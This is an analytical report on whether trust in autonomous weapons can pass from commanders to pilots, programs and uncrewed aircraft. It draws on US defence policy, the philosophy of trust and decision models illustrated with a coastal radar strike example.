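# Delegated trust in autonomous weapons, and whether trust can pass from one agent to another

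## Autonomous weapons, chains of command and the question of trust

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A few such weapons have existed since the 1990s, and the United States now plans to field uncrewed aircraft and other robotic systems in large numbers, some with software that makes choices a person used to make. Most of the people who depend on these machines will never have tested them. A commander may have only a pilot's word, a testing office's approval, or the output of another program that tracks which aircraft is fit for which job. Whether this second-hand trust is justified depends partly on the machines and partly on an older problem in philosophy and computer science, which is whether trusting one party gives someone grounds to trust another that the first party trusts.

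### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs how the US military develops and uses such weapons. The 2012 version used the term "human operator", which the 2023 version shortened to "operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, however, the newer version defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

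The definition depends on target selection, which the directive's glossary defines as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A remotely piloted aircraft is uncrewed but not autonomous, because a person elsewhere actively controls it and chooses what it attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot and guide the missile to the target. A homing missile that a crew fires at a ship they have chosen is semi-autonomous.

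Software that only recommends targets also leaves the decision with a person. If the software is part of a weapon, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control of the choice. If it runs on a planning computer at headquarters, the directive arguably does not cover it, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. The Department calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can watch and stop it, but the weapon still counts as autonomous because the machine picks the target.

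Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* lists several real weapons that are harder to classify. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them, and it arguably met the Pentagon's definition decades before the current debate. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, select and attack a target with no link to an operator. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could keep flying and home in on targets after losing their radio signal, but operators had picked the final targets on their screens.

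The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril are harder to classify. The company says they can carry out a whole mission with a person only supervising, but in practice the operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. The same drone is therefore autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the rules its users adopt, and what they trust it to do changes with those rules.

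Some writers drop the yes-or-no classification. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of British and allied policy, Krause (2021) treated autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how people command the machine, which kinds of decision they hand to it, and how mature and reliable it is. This probably describes the engineering better, but the line at target selection remains useful for thinking about trust because it marks the point where people begin to depend on a machine's choice of whom or what to attack.

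Even that distinction can become hard to draw during a mission. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. An operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice still covers each tank the swarm then hunts down on its own.

### Trusting someone to do something

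Most philosophers who write about trust regard "the commander trusts the pilot" as shorthand for a three-place relation, in which A (the trustor) trusts B (the trustee) to do X (a task). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* credits the distinction to Horsburgh (1960) and illustrates it with a neighbour whom you might trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter.

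Without the task X, "A trusts B" leaves out what would count as failure and which evidence matters, and a trustor needs to know both. A neighbour who forgets to water your plants has let you down only if that was the job. A drone's long record of hitting fixed radar sites is good evidence that it will hit another one, but very little reason to let it tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. "We trust this drone" does not distinguish between these tasks. For a weapon, X also has to include the conditions, including the terrain, the weather and whether the enemy is jamming its signals. US approval rules similarly call for a new review when a weapon's targets or surroundings change substantially.

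A minority of philosophers hold that the two-place form of trust is the basic one. Paul Faulkner argues from infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of a task. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love and friendship, pointing out that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as basically love of her for some particular thing. Katherine Hawley's account suggests a reply, since it derives general trust from the specific kind by treating it as reliance on someone to meet whatever commitments they may have. The dispute is a real one about human relationships, but it matters less for weapons, because the minority's examples come from intimate ties in which nobody is choosing a tool for a job. An officer deciding whether to release a weapon has to ask what it can do and under which conditions, whichever form of trust is more basic between people.

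The three-place form also makes it easier to see how trust goes wrong. Krause describes two mismatches between a machine's competence and its freedom to act. Users are liable to trust a machine too much when it has wide freedom but little competence. They under-use a capable machine and miss opportunities when it has little freedom. In both cases the task does not fit the machine. Calibrated trust matches how well the trustee performs a particular task, so a single score for "trust in the system" can be too high for one job and too low for another.

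### A commander, a pilot, a program and four aircraft

Suppose a commander orders a fighter pilot to destroy the air-defence radars along a stretch of coast. The pilot flies with four uncrewed aircraft and lets a coordinating program manage them. The program compares their positions, fuel, sensors and remaining weapons, and assigns a strike to one of the four. That aircraft searches its part of the coast, picks out a radar and attacks it with no further input from the pilot. The commander knows the pilot well but has examined neither the program nor the aircraft.

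The aircraft is an autonomous weapon because it selects the radar. It would have been semi-autonomous if the pilot had marked a particular radar on a screen. The program is harder to classify, because it chooses which weapon to send and may never choose a target, but the result still depends on it. Just Security raises this problem in discussing "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for using AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. A policy written around individual weapons may not cover autonomy in the network connecting them.

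In three-place form, the commander trusts the pilot to carry out the mission, the pilot trusts the program to divide up the work, and the program relies on the aircraft to find and hit a radar. (Reliance is weaker than trust, since one can depend on something to behave in a certain way without trusting it.) The task is different at every step. The commander's high opinion of the pilot presumably rests on years of watching the pilot fly and make decisions under pressure, and may have nothing to do with the pilot's judgment of software.

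The list contains no relation between the commander and the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft mistakes a harbour's civilian navigation radar for a military one and destroys it. The commander and everyone in the harbour were depending on the aircraft not to do this. Any grounds the commander had for depending on the aircraft came through the pilot and the program.

Those grounds may also lie outside the chain of command. The pilot has probably not tested the program either, and may trust it because the squadron trained with it or because its maker has a good reputation. Krause notes that trust in a system depends partly on trust in its owner, its inventor and the organisation that issues it. So some of the commander's confidence in a strike could rest on trust in a company whose engineers the commander has never met.

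### Adoption in late 2026

The US Air Force is testing or planning something close to each part of this example. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to work alongside crewed ones. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, ground testing began by May 2025, and one prototype, the YFQ-42A, flew that August, less than two years after the program started. On a panel published as the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich predicted that crewed and uncrewed aircraft would team up at scale within five years, in both large exercises and operations. These aircraft are usually described as semiautonomous, so the aircraft in the example, which picks its own target, is more autonomous.

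Software is also moving into the coordinating role. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*, listed battle management among the service's uses of AI, along with cyber defence and predicting when equipment will need repair. It is less certain that the people involved will accept this. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that the Air Force's plans depend on whether airmen trust AI, and that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Five years earlier, Krause had judged that trust in such systems was underdeveloped among the armed forces and that research on the subject was thin.

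Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, thinks that operators will learn to trust the new aircraft through simulations and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he told a July 2026 roundtable, as Stassis reported in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). This is sensible advice for the pilot who takes part, but it helps the commander in the example less, because the commander was not in the simulator and has to rely on the pilot's account.

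The time available for checking is also shrinking. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September conference panel on defence against drones, where Michael Hiatt of Epirus argued that trust in a system is crucial when an attack leaves only seconds to respond. He expects people to start the process and eventually to have no part in it. Epirus supplies counter-drone weapons, so it has an interest in that future. Still, a person with a few seconds cannot inspect the system, so any good reason for trusting it has to exist before the attack begins.

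Policy is moving in the same direction. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the 2023 directive. No revised text appears to have come out, so the definitions above are still the ones to use, though they may change.

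The largest organisational change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, citing advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and October 1, 2027 for the command to reach initial capability. Creating the command requires legislation. If Congress does not provide it, the memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate existing authorities.

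The services are reorganising too. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each will set up a component command. In *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, Scanlon (2026) described an October 1 order for an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

The plans will probably widen the gap between the people who test a system and the people who depend on it. The new command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in quantity, and Hegseth wants operators and engineers to keep adapting them in short cycles close to the front. More people will then depend on machines they have not examined, and part of any test record will describe an earlier version of the machine. None of this proves that the United States is about to deploy weapons that choose their own targets.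 The command will deal with unmanned systems in general, and an unmanned drone can still have a pilot on the ground. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it deploys none.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Many philosophers think that trust, unlike reliance, requires something of the trustee, such as goodwill or a commitment, and a drone may not be capable of either. If they are right and a drone has neither, the commander does not trust the drone, however the pilots and programs are arranged.

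Whether trust can be delegated is a separate question. Delegation ordinarily means giving another agent a task, with some authority and discretion to carry it out, as the commander does when giving the pilot the mission. Delegated trust means letting another agent decide, on one's behalf, whom or what to trust. The commander could delegate the mission without delegating trust, for instance by giving the pilot a fixed list of permitted software. The commander could also let a software specialist decide which programs deserve trust without giving that specialist any part in the mission.

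Another question is whether trust passes along a chain when nobody has decided that it should. If the commander trusts the pilot, and the pilot trusts the program, does the commander thereby trust the program, or at least have a reason to? A relation that always carries over in this way, such as "taller than", is called transitive. For trust, the question is both psychological and normative. The commander may feel at ease about the aircraft because the pilot does. Experiments can measure that feeling, but they cannot show on their own that it is warranted.

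Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If machines can only be relied on, not trusted, the pilot's experience with the program might still give the commander a good reason to rely on it. Even if machines can be trusted and the commander has expressly left the choice of software to the pilot, the commander's confidence in the aircraft could be misplaced, because an excellent pilot may be a poor judge of which program should assign strikes.

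## What it means to trust a weapon

Annette Baier, whose 1986 work set the terms for most later philosophy of trust, distinguished trust from mere reliance. People who rely on a clock may miss a train if it stops, but the clock has not betrayed them. Baier thought only a person could betray someone, and she took the possibility of betrayal as the sign of real trust.

We can trust a person or merely rely on them. Nguyen illustrates Baier's point in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague stays home one day, the lecturer may be late but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could fairly feel betrayed, despite depending on the colleague no more than before.

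Baier explained the difference by goodwill. On her account, to trust people is to count on their goodwill towards you, and to be betrayed is to discover that they had none. Onora O'Neill objected that patients may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any goodwill. Most later writers have dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill but kept the general shape of her theory. Karen Jones holds that when someone is counting on trustworthy people to do something, they treat that as a reason to do it. Hawley's account, which appeals to commitments, may be the easiest to apply to military life, and it fits both the doctor and the colleague who promised to knock.

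A drone fails all of these tests. It has no goodwill, it does not care that anyone is counting on it, and it has promised nothing. The organisations behind it are better candidates for trust, since Hawley allows that people can trust groups such as companies and nations. Sanford Goldberg similarly holds that someone who feels betrayed by a designed object, such as a broken phone, is really holding its makers to account. A pilot whose aircraft destroys a civilian navigation radar might likewise feel betrayed by the company that built the aircraft, or by the office that approved it.

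This keeps trust between people, but it raises a problem with weapons that choose their own actions. A company can commit itself to a level of performance under stated conditions, but the pilot most needs assurance when the weapon meets conditions that nobody stated. It is unclear that the company has committed itself to anything in those conditions, and without a commitment, on Hawley's account, there would be nothing to trust the company for.

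### Forms of trust that a machine can receive

Nguyen thinks Baier's successors have overlooked a form of trust that people place in objects all the time, such as a climber's trust in a rope or a walker's trust in the ground. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but keeps testing it, and so does not trust it. Because this kind of trust is a general disposition not to question, it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

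Nguyen also offers an explanation of why people speak of being betrayed by a rope. When they stop questioning a thing, they make it part of how they think and act, much as they do with their own memory or hands, so its failure feels like the failure of a part of themselves. Nguyen treats this as one form of trust alongside Baier's, and does not accept that it is always really trust in the makers, because a climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, and the people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work.

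Nguyen's account of trust probably describes how people use automated weapons, but it is dangerous as advice. On the third day of the 2003 Iraq War, a US Patriot missile battery identified a British fighter returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both men on board. About a week and a half later, a Patriot made the same mistake with an American plane and killed its pilot. According to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, people were supervising the nearly automatic battery but deferred to the machine's analysis. They trusted it in Nguyen's sense. Nguyen defends this attitude on the grounds that people with limited attention cannot question everything. That is certainly true of a crew with seconds to decide, but it gives the crew no basis for choosing which things to stop questioning.

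Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, doubts that all these theories describe a single attitude. People stretch a basic notion of trust to fit new situations, so a search for strict rules about what counts as trust will fail. Simpson suggests asking why trust matters, and finds two main types, one that follows the evidence and one that goes beyond it. Richard Holton's shopkeeper goes beyond the evidence by putting a convicted petty thief on the till, because the thief will never rejoin society if everyone refuses to do such things. There can also be pressure to trust out of respect. If you ask a passer-by the way to the station and then immediately ask the next one, you insult the first.

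Neither of these reasons applies to a drone. Checking its work does not insult it, and giving it a second chance will not make it more reliable. That leaves the evidence, which Simpson thinks trust should normally follow anyway. But the people around the drone can still create pressure to trust it without evidence. A commander who asks to see test results for the program the pilot has chosen may seem to doubt the pilot, so out of respect the commander may rely on software that neither of them has examined.

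Defence researchers mostly avoid these disputes by defining trust more loosely. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), published by the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, holds that positive expectations of how an artificial agent will behave may be enough for trust, whatever its intentions and even if it has no motives or moral agency. *Trusted Partners*, from the American research centre CSET, similarly defines trust as confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. Both definitions describe what Baier would have called reliance.

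Balis and O'Neill acknowledge that some people think "trust" is the wrong word. One objection they report is that engineers can build AI so that people remain accountable for it, so nobody needs to trust the machine. They keep the word because computer scientists, governments and the public already use it this way. They also ask for more than a good performance record. Commanders should be able to trust the system's purpose, input data, process and results, as well as the organisation around it. In more mature uses, trust will probably extend to the supplier as well as the machine.

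The looser usage does little harm as long as nobody shifts from one meaning to the other. That shift is tempting because armed forces have their own reasons for wanting people to trust these systems. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) lists several: personnel will not otherwise use them, the public has to trust the armed forces, and allies want confidence in each other's technology. None of these reasons is evidence that a particular weapon deserves trust.

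### The argument that more autonomy means less trust

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, make the most developed argument about trust in autonomous weapons. They ask what soldiers can know about such a weapon, and whether that knowledge is enough for the kinds of trust a battlefield requires. Their argument does not depend on whether a machine can betray anyone.

They distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on judging that the trustee is predictable or reliable, and it suits any artefact. The other, which they call interpersonal trust, comes from understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides for a talk on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call the two "thin" and "thick", or "behavioral" and "cognitive". A soldier with thin trust knows what the trustee will do, but only in known contexts, while a soldier with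 thick trust knows why and can therefore form expectations about new ones. This report calls them reliability-based and reasons-based trust. Most people's trust in their cars is reliability-based, since they expect the engine to start in the morning but have little idea how it works.

The weapons that Roff and Danks have in mind do more than the Pentagon's definition requires. Besides selecting and engaging targets, they recognise and respond to changes in context and make plans that reach beyond the immediate goal. When the two wrote, they thought such weapons probably belonged to the near future. The radar-hunting Harpy would not qualify. The argument then runs as follows:

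1. Soldiers need only reliability-based trust in their equipment. A rifle or a truck has no reasons for what it does, and the explanation of its behaviour is purely mechanical.
2. Soldiers need reasons-based trust in one another. Conditions in battle change quickly, and no training can cover them all, so soldiers have to know why their comrades act as they do.
3. An autonomous weapon can do new things in familiar conditions and will adapt to unfamiliar ones. Soldiers will therefore find it hard to know what it will do.
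4. The weapon does not have human beliefs, desires or reasons, so soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts.
5. Therefore, under current training, doctrine and practice, there are serious barriers to soldiers trusting such a weapon in either way.

Roff and Danks call the result paradoxical because it means that more autonomy brings less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. Extra autonomy is supposed to make the weapon more useful, but it also removes the predictability that makes ordinary equipment trustworthy, without providing another basis for trust.

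The barriers to trust come from how armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons. Roff and Danks suggest changes to all three, including giving the weapon a specialised handler, and do not conclude that trust is impossible. The British training card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, written for defence project teams, repeats their distinction and separates predictable autonomy, which follows predefined rules in well-defined environments, from adaptive autonomy, which learns and changes its behaviour. The argument is mainly about adaptive autonomy.

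### How well the premises hold up

The claim that equipment needs only reliability-based trust is weaker when the equipment includes software. The Patriot battery was equipment, but its crew would have done better to know why it had classified a returning jet as a missile. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a proposal for grading how far people can trust autonomous space systems, treats understanding a machine's methods and design purpose as just as important to trust as its performance. Roff and Danks could answer that the Patriot failed as equipment because it could not reliably tell friendly aircraft from missiles. But its crew seem to have learned of that unreliability from the deaths, and understanding how the battery classified aircraft might have warned them earlier.

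The premise about soldiers has a different problem, since people are opaque too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) points out that we trust other people in every sense of the word without being able to see into their minds, and concludes that trust has never required transparency.

This is a good objection to anyone who demands a full view of a machine's workings, but Roff and Danks need less than that. A rough idea of what a comrade cares about may be enough. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, give the example of Leonidas at Thermopylae, who trusted his badly outnumbered soldiers to stand and fight. Experience of fighting beside them might explain this, but they think the more compelling explanation is that the soldiers valued courage, freedom and Sparta, as he did. Soldiers often know less about each other than Leonidas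 knew about his men. Someone posted next to a stranger from another regiment knows the stranger's training and orders but very little about their character. If trust in that stranger counts as reasons-based, a weapon has to meet a lower standard than the phrase "values, beliefs, and dispositions" suggests.

The claim that autonomous weapons are unpredictable matters much more, and assessing it requires knowing what people need to predict. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagined ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it would move through the room or what it would consider hostile. He said the robot needs to be predictable with regard to what the person intended.

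By that standard, everybody needs to know whom the robot will treat as hostile, but few people need to know its path. Similarly, a homing missile's exact path is harder to predict than an unguided bomb's, but its point of impact is usually easier to predict because it corrects its course on the way. So a weapon's freedom to choose its own means can make the result more predictable. But reliability-based trust suffers when the weapon is free to choose its target or decide what counts as success.

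Even this kind of freedom might be tolerable if the weapon had passed enough tests. Wood imagines an opaque military system that always works as intended across a huge range of test conditions, and argues that people could reasonably consider it capable and reliable without understanding it. As far as the tests go, this seems right. If a weapon passes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But this calculation assumes that missions will resemble the trials, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Danks gives the example of putting tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit sign. He expects that adversaries will always find some equivalent for weapons, and that designers can at best make the search take more resources than it is worth.

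Danks also said that engineers are good at building AI systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that such systems are not necessarily good at working out which context they are in or noticing when it changes. This may be the best defence of the premise. If a weapon could recognise when it was outside the conditions it had been tested in, and stop, reliability-based trust would be enough for many missions. Without that ability, a person has to notice the change, and in the coastal strike the pilot may be too far away to do so.

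Other writers disagree about how much follows from unpredictability. Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, finds that some of the standard ethical arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, but still concludes that their unpredictability makes them problematic at present. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unpredictability should affect how, when and where armed forces use these weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a weapon's predictability depends partly on where it is used. A radar-hunting aircraft might be predictable enough over open sea but not over a harbour full of civilian transmitters, which is a reason to restrict where it flies. Wood adds that, wherever a weapon is used, the laws of war require combatants to be able to control its effects, so using a grossly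 unpredictable one would be unlawful whether or not anybody trusted it.

The remaining premise is that because a weapon lacks human reasons, soldiers will not know why it acts. This inference is open to question. According to Danks himself, to trust a system in a surprising situation, a person would need to know what it prioritises, how it values the world and what actions are available to it. An engineer could answer these questions about a program without supposing that it has a mind.

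Chhogyal and colleagues show what such an answer could look like. Their model gives A's trust in B to carry out an action x as a weighted sum:

T(A, B, x) = α · R + β · K

Here R is A's assessment of B from past behaviour, K is an assessment from knowledge of B, and α and β are the weights. If A has no history with B, R is zero and A's trust in B depends on K alone. In the model, K is based only on knowledge of B's values, and equals the number of values that A and B share for this action minus the number of A's values that conflict with B's.

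Suppose the pilot cares about four things in a strike: destroying the radar, sparing civilians, staying inside the mission area and bringing the aircraft home. One aircraft's program also gives weight to destroying the radar and staying inside the area, but it gives weight to firing at the earliest opportunity too, which conflicts with sparing civilians. Two shared values minus one conflict gives this aircraft a score of 1. A second aircraft's program has the same two shared values but treats the aircraft as expendable, which conflicts only with bringing it home, so it also scores 1. The pilot would have good reason to prefer the second aircraft, but the score doesn't reflect this because it weights every value equally.

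Weighting the values would fix that, but the model also assumes that programmers have explicitly written in each agent's values. This might be roughly true of a weapon that plans towards stated goals. A system that has learned its behaviour from data may contain no such list, and Roff and Danks have doubts about applying human concepts of belief and desire, particularly to learning systems. One possible remedy is software that generates explanations for its own outputs. Wood warns that these explanations may be as opaque as the system, and that a machine that gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none.

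So the paradox is best understood as a tendency. More autonomy lowers justified trust when it makes targets and outcomes harder to predict and nobody can find out what the machine prioritises, but it need not do so otherwise. Roff and Danks are also concerned with justified trust, which may differ from the trust soldiers actually feel. The Patriot crews deferred too much, but an experiment described in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* found that US service members can be sceptical of working beside AI-enabled systems, and that their willingness varies with technical, operational and oversight considerations. This is some evidence against the assumption that troops will trust these systems automatically, an assumption the article finds in US military concepts.

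### Accurate weapons that ignore civilians

Trust based on reliability leaves open what the weapon is reliable at. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied how ordinary people use words about trust, and found that the words fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust. People tend to judge machines by performance, and other people by both performance and morality.

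Wood uses this division to show that a weapon can perform well and still be morally bad. A targeting system that almost always finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but ignores whether civilians are nearby and how many, deserves a great deal of performance trust and very little moral trust. The law of war's principle of proportionality in many cases forbids a strike that would do too much harm to civilians, even when the weapon is certain to hit. A second system that often holds its fire near civilians would look less reliable if testers counted only destroyed vehicles, but it could still be more ethical.

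A testing office should certainly define the task as "destroy the vehicles without disproportionate harm to civilians", and by that definition the first system is just bad at its job. But the moral part is still necessary, because proportionality calls for weighing the military advantage of a strike against the harm it will probably do, and nobody can write out the right answer for every case beforehand. People trust a conscientious officer with such decisions partly because they expect the officer to care about the civilians when the instructions don't cover the case.

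It is doubtful that a machine can meet that expectation. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) argues that morality affects how people act when others trust them but does not influence what technology does. Wood, however, thinks people might reasonably call a system ethical if it always opts for restraint when the target is unclear or the expected harm is high, although he admits the word is awkward for a machine. The two views are compatible if the restraint comes from the designers, who acted on moral considerations and built a machine whose behaviour reflects those considerations in the situations they foresaw. Wood also suggests that built-in safeguards can show that the people deploying the system sincerely respect the laws of war. In that case much of the moral trust would be trust in those people.

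A single trustworthiness rating would also hide the effect of the mission. Wood compares a humanitarian peacekeeping force with a regular army fighting an equal opponent. The peacekeepers may find a highly lethal attack drone deeply untrustworthy because it is unlikely to help them do their job, while the army trusts the same drone because it is so deadly.

### Whether civilians could trust a robot army

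Civilians, as well as soldiers, have to decide whether to trust these weapons. Simpson argues that armies made up mainly of autonomous robots could not win a counter-insurgency, a war against irregular fighters who hide among civilians, because winning such a war requires the civilians' trust. His argument is about robots operating on the ground among the population, so it applies only loosely to four aircraft attacking a coast.

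For Simpson, civilians who trust soldiers expect the soldiers to take them into account when deciding how to act, which is more than expecting them to behave predictably. This trust is rational only if civilians have evidence about what motivates the soldiers. Simpson considers the most important motive to be good character, meaning a stable disposition to value certain things and the competence to act sensibly on them. Robots have no such motive. They follow rules, and the rules will produce perverse results in situations their programmers did not foresee. Civilians would therefore be irrational to trust them.

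He adds that better robots would not fix the plan. The moral appeal of a robot army is that machines are destroyed in place of people. If a robot could act from good character, people would empathise with it and hold it responsible, and sending it to be destroyed in a person's place would lose that appeal.

Simpson also argues that sending robots would make civilians doubt a government's commitment. Robots are expendable, so a government that uses them risks less by entering a war and loses less by giving up. Civilians would therefore hesitate to side with a force that might soon be gone. Simpson finds some comfort in this conclusion, because war is more likely to remain a last resort if both sides lose lives.

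A critic of Simpson rejects both claims. On commitment, the critic doubts that civilians would interpret the robots as he predicts. A government that loses no soldiers faces less pressure at home to withdraw, so civilians could equally take robots as a sign that it will stay for years. If robots were better than people at protecting civilians, a government that kept the robots at home might seem not to care. Civilians might not even be able to tell heavily armoured robots from human troops. These objections are guesses about what civilians would think, as is Simpson's prediction, and only studying civilians who live with such forces can settle the question. Still, the objections show that robots need not send the signal Simpson describes.

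On character, the critic argues that Simpson demands something human soldiers rarely provide either. Soldiers act under orders and face punishment if they disobey, so a villager who sees them behaving well cannot tell whether they are good or just avoiding punishment. Foreign troops may also have very different values from the people they protect. And the trustor does not always want good character. Civilians might rely on soldiers to shoot insurgents on sight, but a soldier with a conscience might hesitate and try to take prisoners instead.

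The critic proposes basing trust on roles instead of character, an idea taken from the philosopher Zac Cogley. Car owners trust their regular mechanic to do a mechanic's job, and feel let down if the work is bad, without knowing anything about the mechanic's wider morals. Civilians might trust a robot force in the same limited way if they had evidence that it would keep to its role. The critic goes further and suggests that a robot may only need to seem like a suitable trustee. People are quick to respond socially to machines. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot that mostly turned their own sentences back on them, believed that it understood them.

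The appeal to roles is the better part of this reply, because it lowers the standard to one that people apply to strangers every day and fits Hawley's idea that trust depends on commitments. But unlike a present-day robot, the mechanic knows that the customer is counting on the repair and can recognise an obligation to do it properly. The critic concedes that trusting such a robot may for now amount to little more than reliance. The point about appearances is a weaker answer to Simpson, who was asking when trust is rational, because ELIZA's users show only that people can trust a machine without good grounds. The critic accepts that civilians who had seen nothing go wrong could reasonably trust a robot that was in fact very dangerous.

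Mere reliance might be enough for some purposes. A villager who is confident that the robots at a checkpoint will never fire on an unarmed person can walk to market, whatever the robots' motives. But reliance probably would not be enough for the cooperation that counter-insurgents want, such as informing on neighbours, because informers need someone to take their side when circumstances change.

Simpson has also defended character-based trust against the objection that good character is too hard to detect. He argues that people can rely on the judgment of others, or on the institutions a person belongs to, rather than judge character themselves. The critic replies that civilians would then need reasons to trust those institutions, each of which could probably vouch for the force only in limited respects. The critic adds that finding such reasons in the middle of a war may be impractical.

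## What a commander hands over when delegating

Armed forces give tasks to machines whether or not philosophers agree that machines can be trusted. A commander who gives a task to a person usually also hands over the authority to act, discretion to choose the means, and responsibility for the result. A machine probably takes on only the task and some of the discretion.

### Task, authority, discretion and responsibility

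A commander can hand a task to a machine. The aircraft in the coastal strike can search its part of the coast, find a radar and attack it. Testers have to assess its competence task by task. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, points out that a recent AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task rated at 30 hours of expert work, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

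Authority is harder to hand to a machine. It is a permission that others must respect and that its holder has a duty not to exceed. A pilot who attacks something outside the order has disobeyed. An aircraft can operate within limits that somebody has set, but it seems odd to say that it holds a permission or disobeys one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the Pentagon's directive, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, takes this literally and argues that respect requires the ability to break a rule, which subordinates have and tools lack. The wording makes better sense as a demand that the people who design and field these systems not let software go beyond what an authorised person has allowed. On this reading, the aircraft has no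 authority of its own and acts on the pilot's.

A machine can have discretion, at least in the practical sense that nobody else makes the choice. The pilot might let the aircraft choose its route, timing and radar, or even whether to attack. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, suggest that the important boundary is between choosing means and setting one's own ends. A program may do something that works like weighing reasons while still pursuing the ends its programmers gave it.

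Responsibility differs from the other three because the person who delegates keeps it, even when the recipient accepts some too. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is relieved of command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep in her cabin. A captain answers for the ship whether or not she is on the bridge. The officer on watch presumably answers for it too, so delegation between people adds a responsible person. Delegation to an AI agent adds no one, and Nichols writes that answerability does not follow tasks down the chain. Officers can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, but they can only withdraw an AI agent from the mission, and the commander bears the responsibility that a human subordinate would have shared.

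### Evaluating, deciding and delegating

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, cognitive scientists who study trust between people and software, describe delegation as the last of three stages. The trustor first evaluates whether the trustee can do the task in the given conditions and whether it will. The trustor then compares the trustee with the alternatives and decides whether to rely on it. Finally, the trustor hands over the task. People use the word "trust" for all three stages.

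A commander's opinion of a weapon does not always match the decision to delegate to it. A pilot may think highly of an aircraft and still attack in person because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. Another pilot, with no other way to reach the radar, may send an aircraft they rate poorly. Someone who sees only that a pilot sent the aircraft cannot tell whether the pilot thought highly of it.

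In simplified form, Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule for the decision is to delegate if

p · S + (1 − p) · F > V

Here p is the trustor's estimate of the chance that the trustee will succeed, S is the value of success, F is the value of failure (usually negative), and V is the value of the best alternative. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the pilot, a failure on an empty stretch of coast is worth −300, and attacking in person is worth 50 after allowing for the danger. Delegating is then better if p is above 0.875. Near the harbour a failure could kill civilians, so the pilot values it at −1,900, and p has to be above 0.975. A pilot who gives the aircraft a 93 per cent chance of success in both places should send it to the empty coast but not to the harbour.

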